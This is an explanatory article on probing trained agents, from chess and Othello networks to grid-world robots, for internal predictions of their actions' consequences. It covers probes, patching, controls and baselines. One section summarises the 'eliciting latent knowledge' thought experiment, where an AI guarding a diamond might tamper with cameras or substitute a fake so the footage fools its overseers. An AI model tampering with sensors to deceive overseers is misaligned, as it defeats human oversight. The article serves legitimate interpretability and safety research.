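# Probing trained agents for predicted consequences of their own actions

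## What does it mean for an agent to predict the consequences of its own actions?

In machine learning, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings, chooses an action, observes what has changed and chooses again. Most agents studied today are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with adjustable numbers (the weights) set by training. No one programs these networks with predictions of what their actions will cause, but training may produce something like such predictions anyway. Researchers have looked for them in the numbers a network computes on the way to a decision. They have studied chess programs, agents that solve box-pushing puzzles, agents with a built-in simulator of the world, and language models that carry out tasks.

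An agent predicts a consequence of its action if, before it acts, its network's activations carry information about how things will stand afterwards. This is a weaker claim than saying that the agent plans. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent as planning only if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under the influence of the result. A prediction, however, could be present in the network without influencing anything.

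### A robot, a vase and a charger

Take a floor of six squares, with a robot in one corner, a charger in another and a vase between them.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | empty | empty | empty |
| Bottom row | robot | vase | charger |

The robot can move up, down, left or right by one square, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it is. Driving onto the vase's square breaks the vase. The robot loses 1 point for each move. It gains 10 points for reaching the charger, which ends the run.

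The robot is the agent. The *state* is everything about the world that affects what can happen next, which here means the robot's square and whether the vase is whole. A *policy* maps what the agent observes to probabilities over its actions. Suppose training has taught this robot to go right on the bottom row, and on the top row to go right to the end and then down. From its starting square it therefore goes right twice, breaks the vase and finishes with 10 − 2 = 8 points.

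Those points are the *reward*, a number that the agent receives after each action. The *value* of a state is the total future reward to expect from it under the agent's policy:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots\right]$$

The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less; with $\gamma = 1$ the starting square has value 8. An *action value*, or Q-value, is the same total when the agent takes a given first action in a state and then follows its policy. For the robot at the start, Q is 8 for "right". It is 7 for "left", because the robot bumps into the wall, loses a point and then carries on as before, and 6 for "up", because that route takes four moves.

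A *transition model* $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. It connects with the other quantities as follows:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\left[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\,\right]$$

The equation reduces future states of the world to a single number, and nobody can recover the states from that number.

This is why the method of training matters. *Model-based* training gives the agent a transition model, ready-made or learned, which it can use to predict what actions will do before taking them. A model-based robot contains a component that takes "start" and "right" as inputs and outputs "middle square, vase broken". *Model-free* training adjusts the policy or the action values directly, by trial and error, without this component. A model-free robot could choose actions using only a list of Q-values, with no entry for broken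 vases. But "model-free" describes how engineers built and trained the agent, not what the network learned to compute. A sufficiently hard task might still lead it to compute consequences.

### Looking inside the network

A network processes its input in stages called *layers*. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its weights and passes on a new list. The numbers a network computes for a particular input are its *activations*. Because the weights stay fixed after training, any information the robot's network has about this vase on this floor must be in its activations.

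Many of the networks in this field are transformers, the design behind language models. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which may be pieces of words, moves in a game or squares of a chessboard, and keeps a running list of numbers for each. This list is the *residual stream*. Layers add to it without overwriting it, as Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, set out:

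$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \sum_h \text{Att}_h(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

The terms $\text{Att}_h$ are *attention heads*, which move information between tokens. Each head computes a weight for every other token and brings in their contents in proportion to those weights. The MLP is a small network that works on each token separately. Since the stream is a running sum, researchers can trace a quantity in it back to the parts that added it.

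*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) defines a *probe* as a classifier or regressor that takes a network's activations as input and learns to predict some feature of interest. To build one for the robot, an experimenter would run the robot on thousands of floors, save its activations, label each set "vase whole" or "vase broken", train the probe on most of them and test it on the rest. The simplest probes are linear, meaning they multiply the activations by a matrix and turn the result into probabilities. More powerful probes can find information that linear ones miss, but they may also compute the feature themselves from other information in the activations. A successful probe of either kind shows only that the information is in the activations, not that the network uses it.

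*Activation patching* tests whether a network uses the information in its activations. The experimenter overwrites some activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, then observes how the output changes (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the Colosseum sentence again but inserts, at one layer and one word, the activation from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two sentences. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) patches in the opposite direction, inserting activations from a slightly altered chess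 position into a run on the original. If the network then chooses a worse move, it needed the information stored in the activations that were replaced.

*Ablation* is a cruder method, in which the experimenter sets an activation, an attention weight or a connection to zero and checks what the network can no longer do. Jenner and colleagues did this with a single attention weight to find out whether the choice of move depended on it. One problem is that the network may never produce a zero there in normal operation, in which case the damage can reflect general disruption as well as the loss of one piece of information.

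In *steering*, unlike ablation, the experimenter adds to the network's activations instead of removing something from them. The experimenter finds a direction $v$ in activation space that corresponds to some feature and adds a multiple of it, $x' = x + \alpha v$, while the network runs. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, derived a direction for player skill from games by stronger and weaker players. Adding it to a chess-playing language model's activations raised the model's win rate against a weak setting of the engine Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with twenty random moves.

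### Five targets for a probe

"The consequences of the agent's actions" can mean several different things, so an experimenter has to decide which of them to train a probe on. The correct readings for the robot on its starting square would be as follows.

| Target of the probe | Correct reading |
|---|---|
| Present state | Robot at bottom left, vase whole |
| The agent's own future actions | Right, right |
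| Future world states | Robot in the middle with the vase broken, then robot at the charger |
| Expected reward | 8 |
| Counterfactual consequence of "up" | Robot at top left, vase whole |

On a single floor, these readings all coincide, so a probe for one could be mistaken for a probe for another. Small changes to the example separate them. A second robot, trained with a 5-point penalty for breaking a vase, goes around by the top row, losing 6 points instead of 3. The present state is identical for both robots, but their future actions differ.

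If the original robot's porcelain vase were replaced with a steel one, the robot would still go right twice, but the vase would be intact at the end. A probe that recovers "right, right" from the activations has therefore found what might be called the robot's intentions, but nothing about whether the vase breaks. The expected reward wouldn't reveal that either, because it is 8 with both vases, since the points don't depend on the vase.

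The counterfactual case also needs different data. This robot never goes up from its starting square on its own, so recordings of its ordinary behaviour contain its *on-policy future* but no example of what "up" leads to. To label the data, someone has to move the robot up and record what happens. *EVOKE* (2026), a study of language-model agents in simulated games, took up to eight states per game, executed up to six candidate actions from each (including actions that fail) and used the simulator's results as labels. Its probe used activations from the last token of the candidate action, which was part of the input. A correct reading in this set-up means that the model can work out the outcome of an action it is given, but not that it considers the same action unprompted when choosing what to do.

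Studies find that probes for these targets behave differently. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B find its way across grids of 7 to 15 squares a side. They trained one probe on the present map and another on the next ten moves. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, the map probe classified about 75% of squares correctly, and the action probe got the first move right 41.5% of the time, against 25% for guessing. After the reasoning, the map probe's accuracy fell to about 60% and the action probe's rose to 66.5%. Because the accuracies moved in opposite directions, the two probes are probably measuring different things. The rise is limited evidence of foresight, though, since the written reasoning may already have stated the move. The best accuracy for five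 moves in a row was 7.3%, against 0.1% for guessing.

Bush and colleagues distinguish between an agent's actions and their effects. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares, they probe separately for the squares that the agent will step onto and for the directions in which it will push the boxes.

### Board states in Othello and chess models

The best-known results in this area concern the present state. In Othello, two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any enemy discs they enclose. Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on 20 million random but legal games, given only as lists of moves, without the board or the rules. It learned to continue games with legal moves, with an error rate of 0.01%. A nonlinear probe on its activations classified each square as black, white or empty with as little as 1.7% error, against about 26% for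 the same kind of probe on an untrained network. When the researchers altered the activations until the probe's output showed one disc flipped, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board.

Linear probes had failed on this network, with errors above 20%, so perhaps the probe was computing the board and the model was not, a concern described in the textbook-style survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Nanda and colleagues largely resolved this concern by changing the labels. When they labelled discs "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy. The result has held up. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calculated that knowing who placed each disc but ignoring all flips gives 81% accuracy, well below the linear probe's 99%. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, report that seven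 different language models trained on Othello all learned to represent the board layout. In chess, Karvonen decoded 99.6% of squares from a model trained on human games, against 74.7% from an untrained one. Erasing a piece from the model's internal board, while leaving the move list unchanged, raised the share of its moves that were legal on the board without that piece from about 41% to 92%.

So these networks represent and use the current board, which a short program could compute from the moves already in the input. Nanda and colleagues' probe for the discs being flipped at each turn comes nearest to detecting a consequence, but it too concerns a move already in the input. Choosing a legal move requires the current board but not the next one, just as the robot can follow its rule "on the bottom row, go right" without representing a broken vase. The Othello network also has little future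 of its own to represent, because it learned from random play, where it can predict which moves are legal but not which of them will be played.

Detecting an expectation about the future in a network would be a further finding, because the input does not contain that expectation. To represent "vase broken" while the vase is whole, a network has to combine the present state, what it is going to do and how the world will respond. Jenner and colleagues report evidence that a chess network represents future moves, and Bush and colleagues report evidence that a Sokoban agent represents future box pushes.

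### The diamond in the vault

One reason to read such expectations comes from AI safety. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A learned predictor takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and outputs what the camera would show afterwards. People judge the predicted footage, a second model learns their judgements, and the system searches for the sequence whose predicted footage looks best. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera so that the footage still looks fine. To predict correctly what a tampered camera will show, the predictor must presumably represent the tampering somewhere in its activations. An overseer who could read it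 there could reject the plan before it ran.

The reader is hard to train because human labels are reliable only where humans can tell what happened. In those cases, a reader that translates what the predictor has computed gives the same answers as one that imitates what a person would conclude from the video. The two disagree when tampering is well hidden, and nobody has labels for those cases. Christiano and colleagues could find no guarantee that training would produce the translator. Board games and grid worlds are easier in this respect because the rules or a simulator supply the true outcome, including outcomes that no camera would show.

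## How can a probe show that an agent predicts the future and does not merely encode the present?

Even with the true outcome as its label, a probe that gives the right answer may have worked that answer out for itself. Suppose that an agent's world is deterministic and that its policy always picks the same action in the same state. Writing $\pi$ for the policy and $T$ for the rule that gives the next state, the future unrolls from the present:

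$$s_1 = T(s_0, \pi(s_0)), \qquad s_2 = T(s_1, \pi(s_1)), \qquad \dots$$

Everything that will happen is therefore a function of $s_0$. If the activations hold a complete encoding of the present, a strong enough probe can learn that function in its own training. It will then predict the future even though the agent's network never computed it. At the extreme, a probe for future chess moves could be a chess engine that takes only the positions of the pieces from the network.

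This recomputation problem also arises in very simple worlds. Suppose an agent starts somewhere in a hall with an exit at the west end and another at the east end. It has learned to leave by the nearer exit or, if a wall blocks that one, by the other. A probe predicts with 95% accuracy which exit the agent will reach, using activations recorded before the agent's first step. The network may have already computed a destination, or the activations may contain only the agent's position and the probe may have learned that agents in the west half usually leave by the west exit.

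### Usable information

Information theory gives the problem an exact form. The mutual information $I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. Let $s$ be everything the agent has observed so far, $h$ the activations that its network computes from $s$, and $Y$ some future event. The data-processing inequality then states that

$$I(h;Y) \le I(s;Y).$$

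Computing $h$ from $s$ cannot add information about the future, though it can lose some. This is true for both a skilled planner and a random network. It also holds when the world or the policy involves chance, provided that $h$ depends only on $s$ and the chance events come later.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that if no two sentences produce the same activations in a language model, the sentence can be recovered from the activations, and the two sides of the inequality are equal. It is then pointless to ask whether the activations contain a sentence's grammar, because they contain exactly as much of it as the sentence does. On this view, an experimenter should always use the strongest probe available, since it gives the tightest estimate of the information, but a perfect probe would reveal facts about language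 and none about the network. Likewise, a perfect probe of an agent would measure how predictable the agent's future is.

What can differ between $s$ and $h$ is how easily a probe can extract $Y$. Pimentel and colleagues urged the field to study this ease of extraction without defining it themselves. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a definition. They fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes, and measure how well the best member of the family can do:

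$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[X](Y)\right], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

Here $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ assigns to the true outcome given input $X$, and $\varnothing$ means no input. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, the definition reduces to ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, computation can create usable information. Their example is an intercepted coded message, which contains the enemy's plans in Shannon's sense but is almost useless to a reader who cannot break the code. Decrypting it greatly increases the usable information without increasing the mutual information.

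The hall is a small example of this. Suppose the agent starts in either half equally often and a wall blocks the nearer exit in half of the layouts. One bit records the agent's half and another records whether the wall is there. Together they determine the exit, so they carry one bit of mutual information about it. But neither bit is informative alone, and a linear probe can only add up their separate contributions. Its best forecast under expected log loss is always 50% for each exit, so it has zero usable information. If the network combines the two bits and stores the result along some direction in its activations, a linear probe on those activations can recover the full bit.

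So a probe can support only the claim that, for a given family of probes, the future is easier to extract from the activations than from the observation. This would mean that the network has computed part of the prediction.

### Comparing with the input and with an untrained network

The most direct control is to train the same kind of probe on the raw observation, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban board. If a wall blocks the nearer exit in 100 of 2,000 test runs in the hall, a baseline that sees only the agent's position and always predicts the nearer exit also scores 95%. Because the overall scores are the same, the experimenter has to score each layout separately to tell whether the probe does better than this baseline.

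| Predictor | Correct on 1,900 open layouts | Correct on 100 blocked layouts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position-only baseline | 1,900 | 0 | 95% |
| Probe that has found only position | 1,900 | 0 | 95% |
| Probe that has found the destination | 1,805 | 95 | 95% |

A probe with 95 correct answers on the blocked layouts must be using more than position. It might be combining position with an encoding of the walls, so a fairer baseline would receive the walls as well. A small nonlinear baseline given both would get every case right in a hall this simple, so the task would be too easy to show whether the agent predicts the future. The comparison is informative when working out the future from the present takes more computation than the probe can do, which is one reason to use chess and Sokoban.

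Subtracting the baseline's score can also hide a real finding. Suppose that the activations encode only whether the agent will take the farther exit, with no trace of where it stands. A probe on them cannot tell east from west and scores 50%, which is 45 points below the position baseline, although the activations contain exactly what the baseline lacks. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the probe the baseline's input $B$ alongside the activations:

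$$\text{Perf}([B; h]) - \text{Perf}([B; \mathbf{0}])$$

The zeros replace the missing activations. In the hall, a probe that could combine the two inputs would reach 100%, a gain of 5 points. Changing the method also changed a finding about the language model RoBERTa. Simple subtraction had suggested that information about parts of speech faded in the later layers. Hewitt and colleagues found that only the part already available from the individual word faded, while the part that depended on context persisted.

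A baseline can use less than the whole observation. For a process that unfolds over time, the step number alone can be a strong baseline. In *Plans Fade Fast* (2026), a probe on a language-model agent's activations predicted a measure of the plan's remaining influence, which falls sharply after the first action. The probe explained 85% of the variance on unseen tasks, while the step number alone explained 58%. The probe accounted for 57% of the variance that the step number left unexplained, and this is the figure that supports a claim about the activations.

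Probing an untrained network provides another baseline. Its random weights still recombine the input, and probes can decode a good deal from the resulting features, as Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience study that scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it pictures of people. Standard analyses found brain regions that predicted social emotions. Probing can produce similar artefacts in networks that have learned nothing. Jenner and colleagues report 92% accuracy for a future chess move, while the same kind of probe gets 15% on an untrained copy, so most of the accuracy is due to training.

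Comparing the trained network with an untrained one doesn't show what training added, however. A trained network might encode only the present, but with the distance to each exit along its own direction, and this alone would make the future easier for a probe to compute. The comparison rules out that the probe computes the whole prediction itself, but it doesn't show how much of the prediction the trained network computes.

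### Random labels and small probes

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn on its own. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one random tag, used wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's tag. A linear probe and a probe with one hidden layer scored almost the same on the real tags (97.2% and 97.3%), but on the random tags the linear probe scored 71.2% and the other 92.8%. Selectivity, their term for the difference between a probe's two scores, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other.

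To apply this to the hall, an experimenter would assign a random exit to each starting square and train the probe on those labels. A probe that learned them well could also have memorised the usual exit for each square. For events in a sequence, position in time can replace the word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) includes such a control for probes that predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting how far along the reasoning is. The control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which leaves position as the only useful cue. All 50 of the main probes scored higher than their shuffled versions, by 0.26 to 0.28 AUROC on average for the two models. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks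 a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

Pimentel and colleagues criticise random-label controls, arguing that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is a legitimate part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. A probe cannot learn a random tag for each word unless the activations identify the word, so the control score also depends on the network. Low selectivity is best taken as a sign that the probe could have memorised the labels, not as proof that it did.

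The obvious remedy is a smaller probe. Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, which raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real task by 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, did not reliably help.

A decoder's design, as well as its size, affects whether it could work out a route itself. For their grid-world agent, Arghal and colleagues built a decoder that outputs all ten future moves at once. A decoder that produced the moves in order could have used each guess to inform the next, and so built a plausible route from very little information. They also compared decoders with one, two and four layers, reasoning that the largest should do best if the decoder were doing the navigation. The two-layer decoder scored 66.5% on the first move after the model's written reasoning, ahead of the one-layer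 decoder (50.6%) and the four-layer decoder. This is weak evidence that the decoder wasn't navigating, because a larger decoder trained on only 3,000 runs may have overfitted.

### New layouts and look-alike presents

None of these controls works if the test data resemble the training data too closely. Successive moments in one run are almost identical and have the same outcome, so splitting the moments at random puts near-copies of training examples in the test set. Each layout must therefore appear in only one of the two sets. Otherwise a probe can succeed by matching a layout to the exit the agent took there in the training data.

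Even then, a probe may learn a task's typical outcome without detecting anything about the run in progress. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, found that a predictor given only each task's failure rate reached an AUROC of up to 0.945 across tasks but exactly 0.5 within a task.

The most demanding test cases look alike in the present but lead to different futures. The blocked layouts are a step in this direction, but an agent bound for the east exit steps east first, and any network that selects actions must represent its next one. A probe could therefore score well by decoding the next move, even if the network doesn't represent the destination. Starting the agent at the bottom of a long corridor that leads north into the middle of the hall excludes this, because its position and first several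 moves are then the same whichever exit it will take. Each pair of halls should differ by one piece of wall, placed so that the agent leaves by different exits. The location of that piece should vary from pair to pair so that no single square reveals the exit.

The probe can use any visible difference, so how subtle the difference is remains a matter of judgement. Jenner and colleagues used a second network to judge this when they chose altered chess positions for activation patching. They kept alterations that changed the strong network's top move but had little effect on the output of a smaller, weaker network. If the weaker network stands in for shallow pattern-matching, then shallow pattern-matching mostly misses the differences that remain.

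### Intentions and predictions

A probe that passes all these tests has found something about the future, but which future depends on the labels. Bush and colleagues label each Sokoban square by what the agent goes on to do during the rest of the episode. These labels record the on-policy future, which combines the agent's choices with the world's response. In the hall, a direction in the activations that the probe decodes as "east exit" could be a forecast that the agent will arrive there. It could equally be a stored instruction to head there, with nothing in the network about what happens on the way. Probe accuracy is the same in both cases as long as the agent always arrives.

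The experiment needs cases in which the same actions have different results, such as a robot following the same route when the vase in its way is porcelain and when it is steel. The experimenter trains a baseline probe to predict whether the vase ends up broken from the observation and the agent's actual future moves. A second probe receives the same inputs plus the network's activations, following the method of Hewitt and colleagues. If the second probe predicts the result better, the network has computed something about how the world responds to the moves.

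### Decodable, used and understood

Belinkov criticises probing because a probe may find information that has no effect on the network's behaviour, and using a baseline does not solve this problem. The probe is trained after the network, and its training does not take into account how the network uses its activations. As an example, Belinkov's review cites Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who trained networks on data in which a linguistic property never varied, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the networks' activations.

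Researchers respond by intervening on the activations, through patching, ablation or steering. Belinkov reports mixed results from early attempts on language models. Giulianelli and colleagues adjusted activations to improve a probe's predictions of whether a subject was singular or plural, and the model then did better on tests of verb agreement. Elazar and colleagues erased properties such as part of speech from the activations, and found that removing a property could do little harm to the model's performance even when a probe could decode that property accurately.

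A single probe can pick up both features that affect a model's answer and features that have little effect on it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split a truth probe for the language model Gemma-2-9B into features using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many rarely active components. They ranked the features by their alignment with the probe and again by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. The top features on the two lists overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating the shared features flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random features. Some of this gap is expected, because the shared features were selected partly for their influence on the answer. The 6% figure is more informative, because a monitor based on the probe would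 depend on those features.

Agents trained by reward in the same way but with different random seeds can differ in how much a decoded state affects their actions. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) tests agents on tasks with a hidden state that they must infer from what they observe. In one task, patching the decoded state changed the agent's action to the correct one for the new state in 4% to 47% of cases, depending on the training seed. Using a random direction of the same length instead did so in 4% to 7% of cases. For at least one of the five agents, the intervention therefore gave no evidence that the decoded state affected the action.

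Failed interventions are harder to interpret than successful ones. Arghal and colleagues patched activations to move the goal or the agent on the map, but this changed the model's action only when they patched every layer at once. The network may not use the map at any single layer, or it may hold so many copies that overwriting one makes no difference. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a similar result in a Gemma model making risky choices. A probe could read from the activations whether an earlier gain or loss had been realised, but steering along the corresponding direction did not reliably change the choices.

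A successful intervention shows that a direction affects what the agent does, but not what the direction represents. Suppose that adding the "east exit" direction sends the agent east. If the direction encodes a destination, the agent should find its way around obstacles to the east exit from any starting square, whereas if it encodes only a movement, the agent should walk east into the first wall it meets. Testing for such differences is more informative than counting how many actions the intervention changes.

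After showing that the agent uses the decoded exit, the next step is to work out from the weights how the network gets from the observation to that exit. The network might contain something like a table of starting squares, with exceptions for walls in familiar places. Or it might pass a signal outwards from each exit through the open squares until one reaches the agent. Either design could yield an exit that a probe can decode and that the agent uses, but only the second works out a route. The table would fail when a wall appears somewhere new, and the signal would fail when the hall is too long for it to cross in the steps available. Such predictions matter because they allow the two explanations to be tested against each other. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives, since it finds that even causal analyses can yield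 plausible explanations of untrained networks. Jenner and colleagues have both probes and interventions for their chess network, but they list the lack of a precise account of its look-ahead as a limitation.

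## Does a chess network represent moves it has not yet played?

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, normally combines a neural network with a search. The network suggests moves, and the search tries them out, along with the opponent's replies, before the engine chooses one. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the search. It receives one position, passes it through 15 layers and outputs a probability for every legal move. Any look-ahead must therefore happen within that single pass.

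The network plays well without the search. A bot running a slightly smaller version of it has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, below the best humans but far above most amateurs. Training on the results of an earlier Leela model's searches pushed the network to produce roughly the same results in one pass. It could have learned to do this by looking ahead or by recognizing which moves usually work in which kinds of position, and training would have rewarded either method.

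### One token per square

Leela's network is a transformer with 109 million parameters, about as many as the small version of the language model GPT-2. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, with a residual stream of 768 numbers. The input for each square specifies what is on it and which other squares some piece could reach from it in one move, so the network doesn't have to learn the geometry of chess. Each layer has 24 attention heads, for a total of 360, and every square can attend to every other.

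To score a move, the network uses the final activations $h$ on only two squares, the source $s$ that the piece leaves and the target $t$ where it lands:

$$\text{score}(s \to t) = f(h_s) \cdot g(h_t)$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are small networks that each output a list of 768 numbers, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the chess network might treat future moves in a similar way and store information about them on their source or target squares, which gave the researchers specific squares to examine.

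The researchers first fine-tuned the network to work from the current position alone, because the original also takes in earlier positions from the game and its output sometimes depended on them for no clear reason. The fine-tuned network played as well as the original.

### A knight sacrifice

Chess players name a square by its column (a to h) and row (1 to 8). In one of the study's puzzles, White's only winning move gives away a knight.

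| Move | Player | What happens | Target square |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | White | Knight goes to g6 and checks the king on h8 | g6 |
| Second | Black | Pawn takes the knight, the only legal reply | g6 |
| Third | White | Rook goes from d4 to h4, checkmate | h4 |

Each player's turn counts as one move here, so White makes the first and third moves. The pawn's capture opens the h column between the rook's new square and the king. Without the checkmate, White would just have lost a knight. A network that chooses the sacrifice because it leads to checkmate therefore needs some information about what a rook could do on h4 two moves later.

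Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles with a principal variation of at least three moves. They discarded every puzzle in which a much smaller Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, gave more than 10% probability to any of the solver's moves. Before they added this filter, their results were noisy, probably because pattern matching was enough to solve many of the puzzles. They also required the full network to give at least 50% to each of the solver's moves, because a failed puzzle has many wrong lines and they couldn't know which one to look for. The small network had to give at least 50% to the opponent's reply, because otherwise the third move would be unpredictable even in principle. These filters left 22,500 puzzles, 2.5% of the original set.

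The principal variation is the best line, which may differ from what the network would play. In the filtered puzzles, however, Leela's own top choice will be the third move of the principal variation if the opponent replies as expected. A probe for that move is therefore a probe for part of the on-policy future.

Activation patching also required a near-copy of each puzzle in which the winning move fails. A program tried a few hundred small changes per puzzle, such as adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. It kept changes that brought the full network's probability for the original move below 10% but lowered the small network's log odds for it by no more than 0.2. (The log odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.) It rejected changes that made the position much better for the solver, since these could displace the original move just by offering a stronger one. Of the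 remaining changes, it picked the one that altered the small network's output least. In the altered version of the knight puzzle, White can still sacrifice the knight and Black can still take it, but a piece or pawn on h6 now blocks the line from the rook on h4 to the king.

### What happens when the future square is damaged

The researchers then patched activations from the altered version into the original puzzle, one square and one layer at a time. In the knight puzzle, patching does the most damage at h6 in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late layers. The effect at h6 is unsurprising because the inputs differ there, and so is the effect at g6, which is one of the two squares from which the network scores the knight move, but neither explanation applies to h4.

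Across the dataset, patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues excluded the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves, then took the most damaging of the other 61 squares in each puzzle. Patching that square lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would take a probability from 50% to about 37%.

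Information on h4 therefore influences whether the network plays the knight to g6. By itself, this doesn't show that the network represents the rook's move. The activation on h4 might only encode a fact about the present board, that a single pawn stands between h4 and h8.

To trace where the information goes, the researchers next patched the output of one attention head at a time. The head labelled L12H12, in layer 12, had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 attention weights was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. In the example, this weight carries information from h4 to g6, where the network needs it to score the knight move. Setting this single weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network, cut the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in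 over 10% of puzzles. A cut of 1.5 lowers a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together generally had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles, zeroing the single weight cut the log odds by less than 1.5, so the head is only part of the explanation.

Other heads seem to compute the consequences of the third move. Jenner and colleagues inspected attention patterns by hand and found 22 heads that link squares a knight's move apart, 27 that do the same for bishops and 29 for rooks. They reasoned that if the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads should carry information from h4 to the squares a rook there would attack. They blocked that flow, leaving open only the connection back to the rook's current square so that the network could still consider the move itself. They tested this on puzzles whose principal variation continues past the third move, and the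 log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of them. Blocking the heads for other piece types, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

This is the best evidence in the study that the network computes a consequence. The rook is still on d4 when the network sees the board, yet the choice of first move depends on connections that fit a rook on h4. The control with other piece types makes it unlikely that the damage came from cutting off a busy square. But the heads probably have simpler uses too, so the experiment doesn't show that they represent the full position after the third move.

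### Reading out the third move

To find out whether the activations identify the third move, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe modelled on L12H12. Given the target square $t_1$ of the first move, which anyone can read from the network's output, the probe assigns each square $y$ a probability of being the third move's target $t_3$:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\left( (h_y^L)^\top U^\top V\, h_{t_1}^L + c \right)$$

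The vector $h_y^L$ holds the 768 activations on square $y$ after layer $L$. The learned matrices $U$ and $V$ reduce the activations on the two squares to 32 numbers each. The probe takes the dot product of these two lists and adds a learned constant $c$ to get a score, and a softmax turns the scores of all 64 squares into probabilities. The probe is bilinear because its score is linear in the activations of each square when the other is held fixed. A second probe of the same form then finds the source square from the target.

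This probe reached 92% accuracy on the third move's target square, against 15% on an untrained copy of the network. It did best after layer 12. The probe can compute little of the answer itself, because it compares two squares at a time and has no direct access to the rest of the board. Any information it uses about the other pieces must already be in the activations on those two squares. The third move is also not obvious, since the small network gives it a probability of at most 10%.

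As in the hall example, the untrained copy is a weak baseline. A stronger baseline would give the probe a good description of the current board and the first move. Jenner and colleagues don't report this comparison, so the 77-point gap combines the effect of the network's information about future moves with the effect of whatever else it learned in training.

### The missing reply

A chess move's consequences depend on the opponent's reply, and the evidence that the network represents this reply is weaker. Patching the target square of the reply (the second move) had no unusually large effect, even in puzzles where it differs from the first move's target square. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be obvious in their puzzles, which is likely, since they selected puzzles with obvious replies. They also point out that hiding the opponent's best reply from the network wouldn't make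 the first move look worse. The patching experiments measure only how much the network's preference for the correct move falls, so they could miss a representation of the reply that the network uses.

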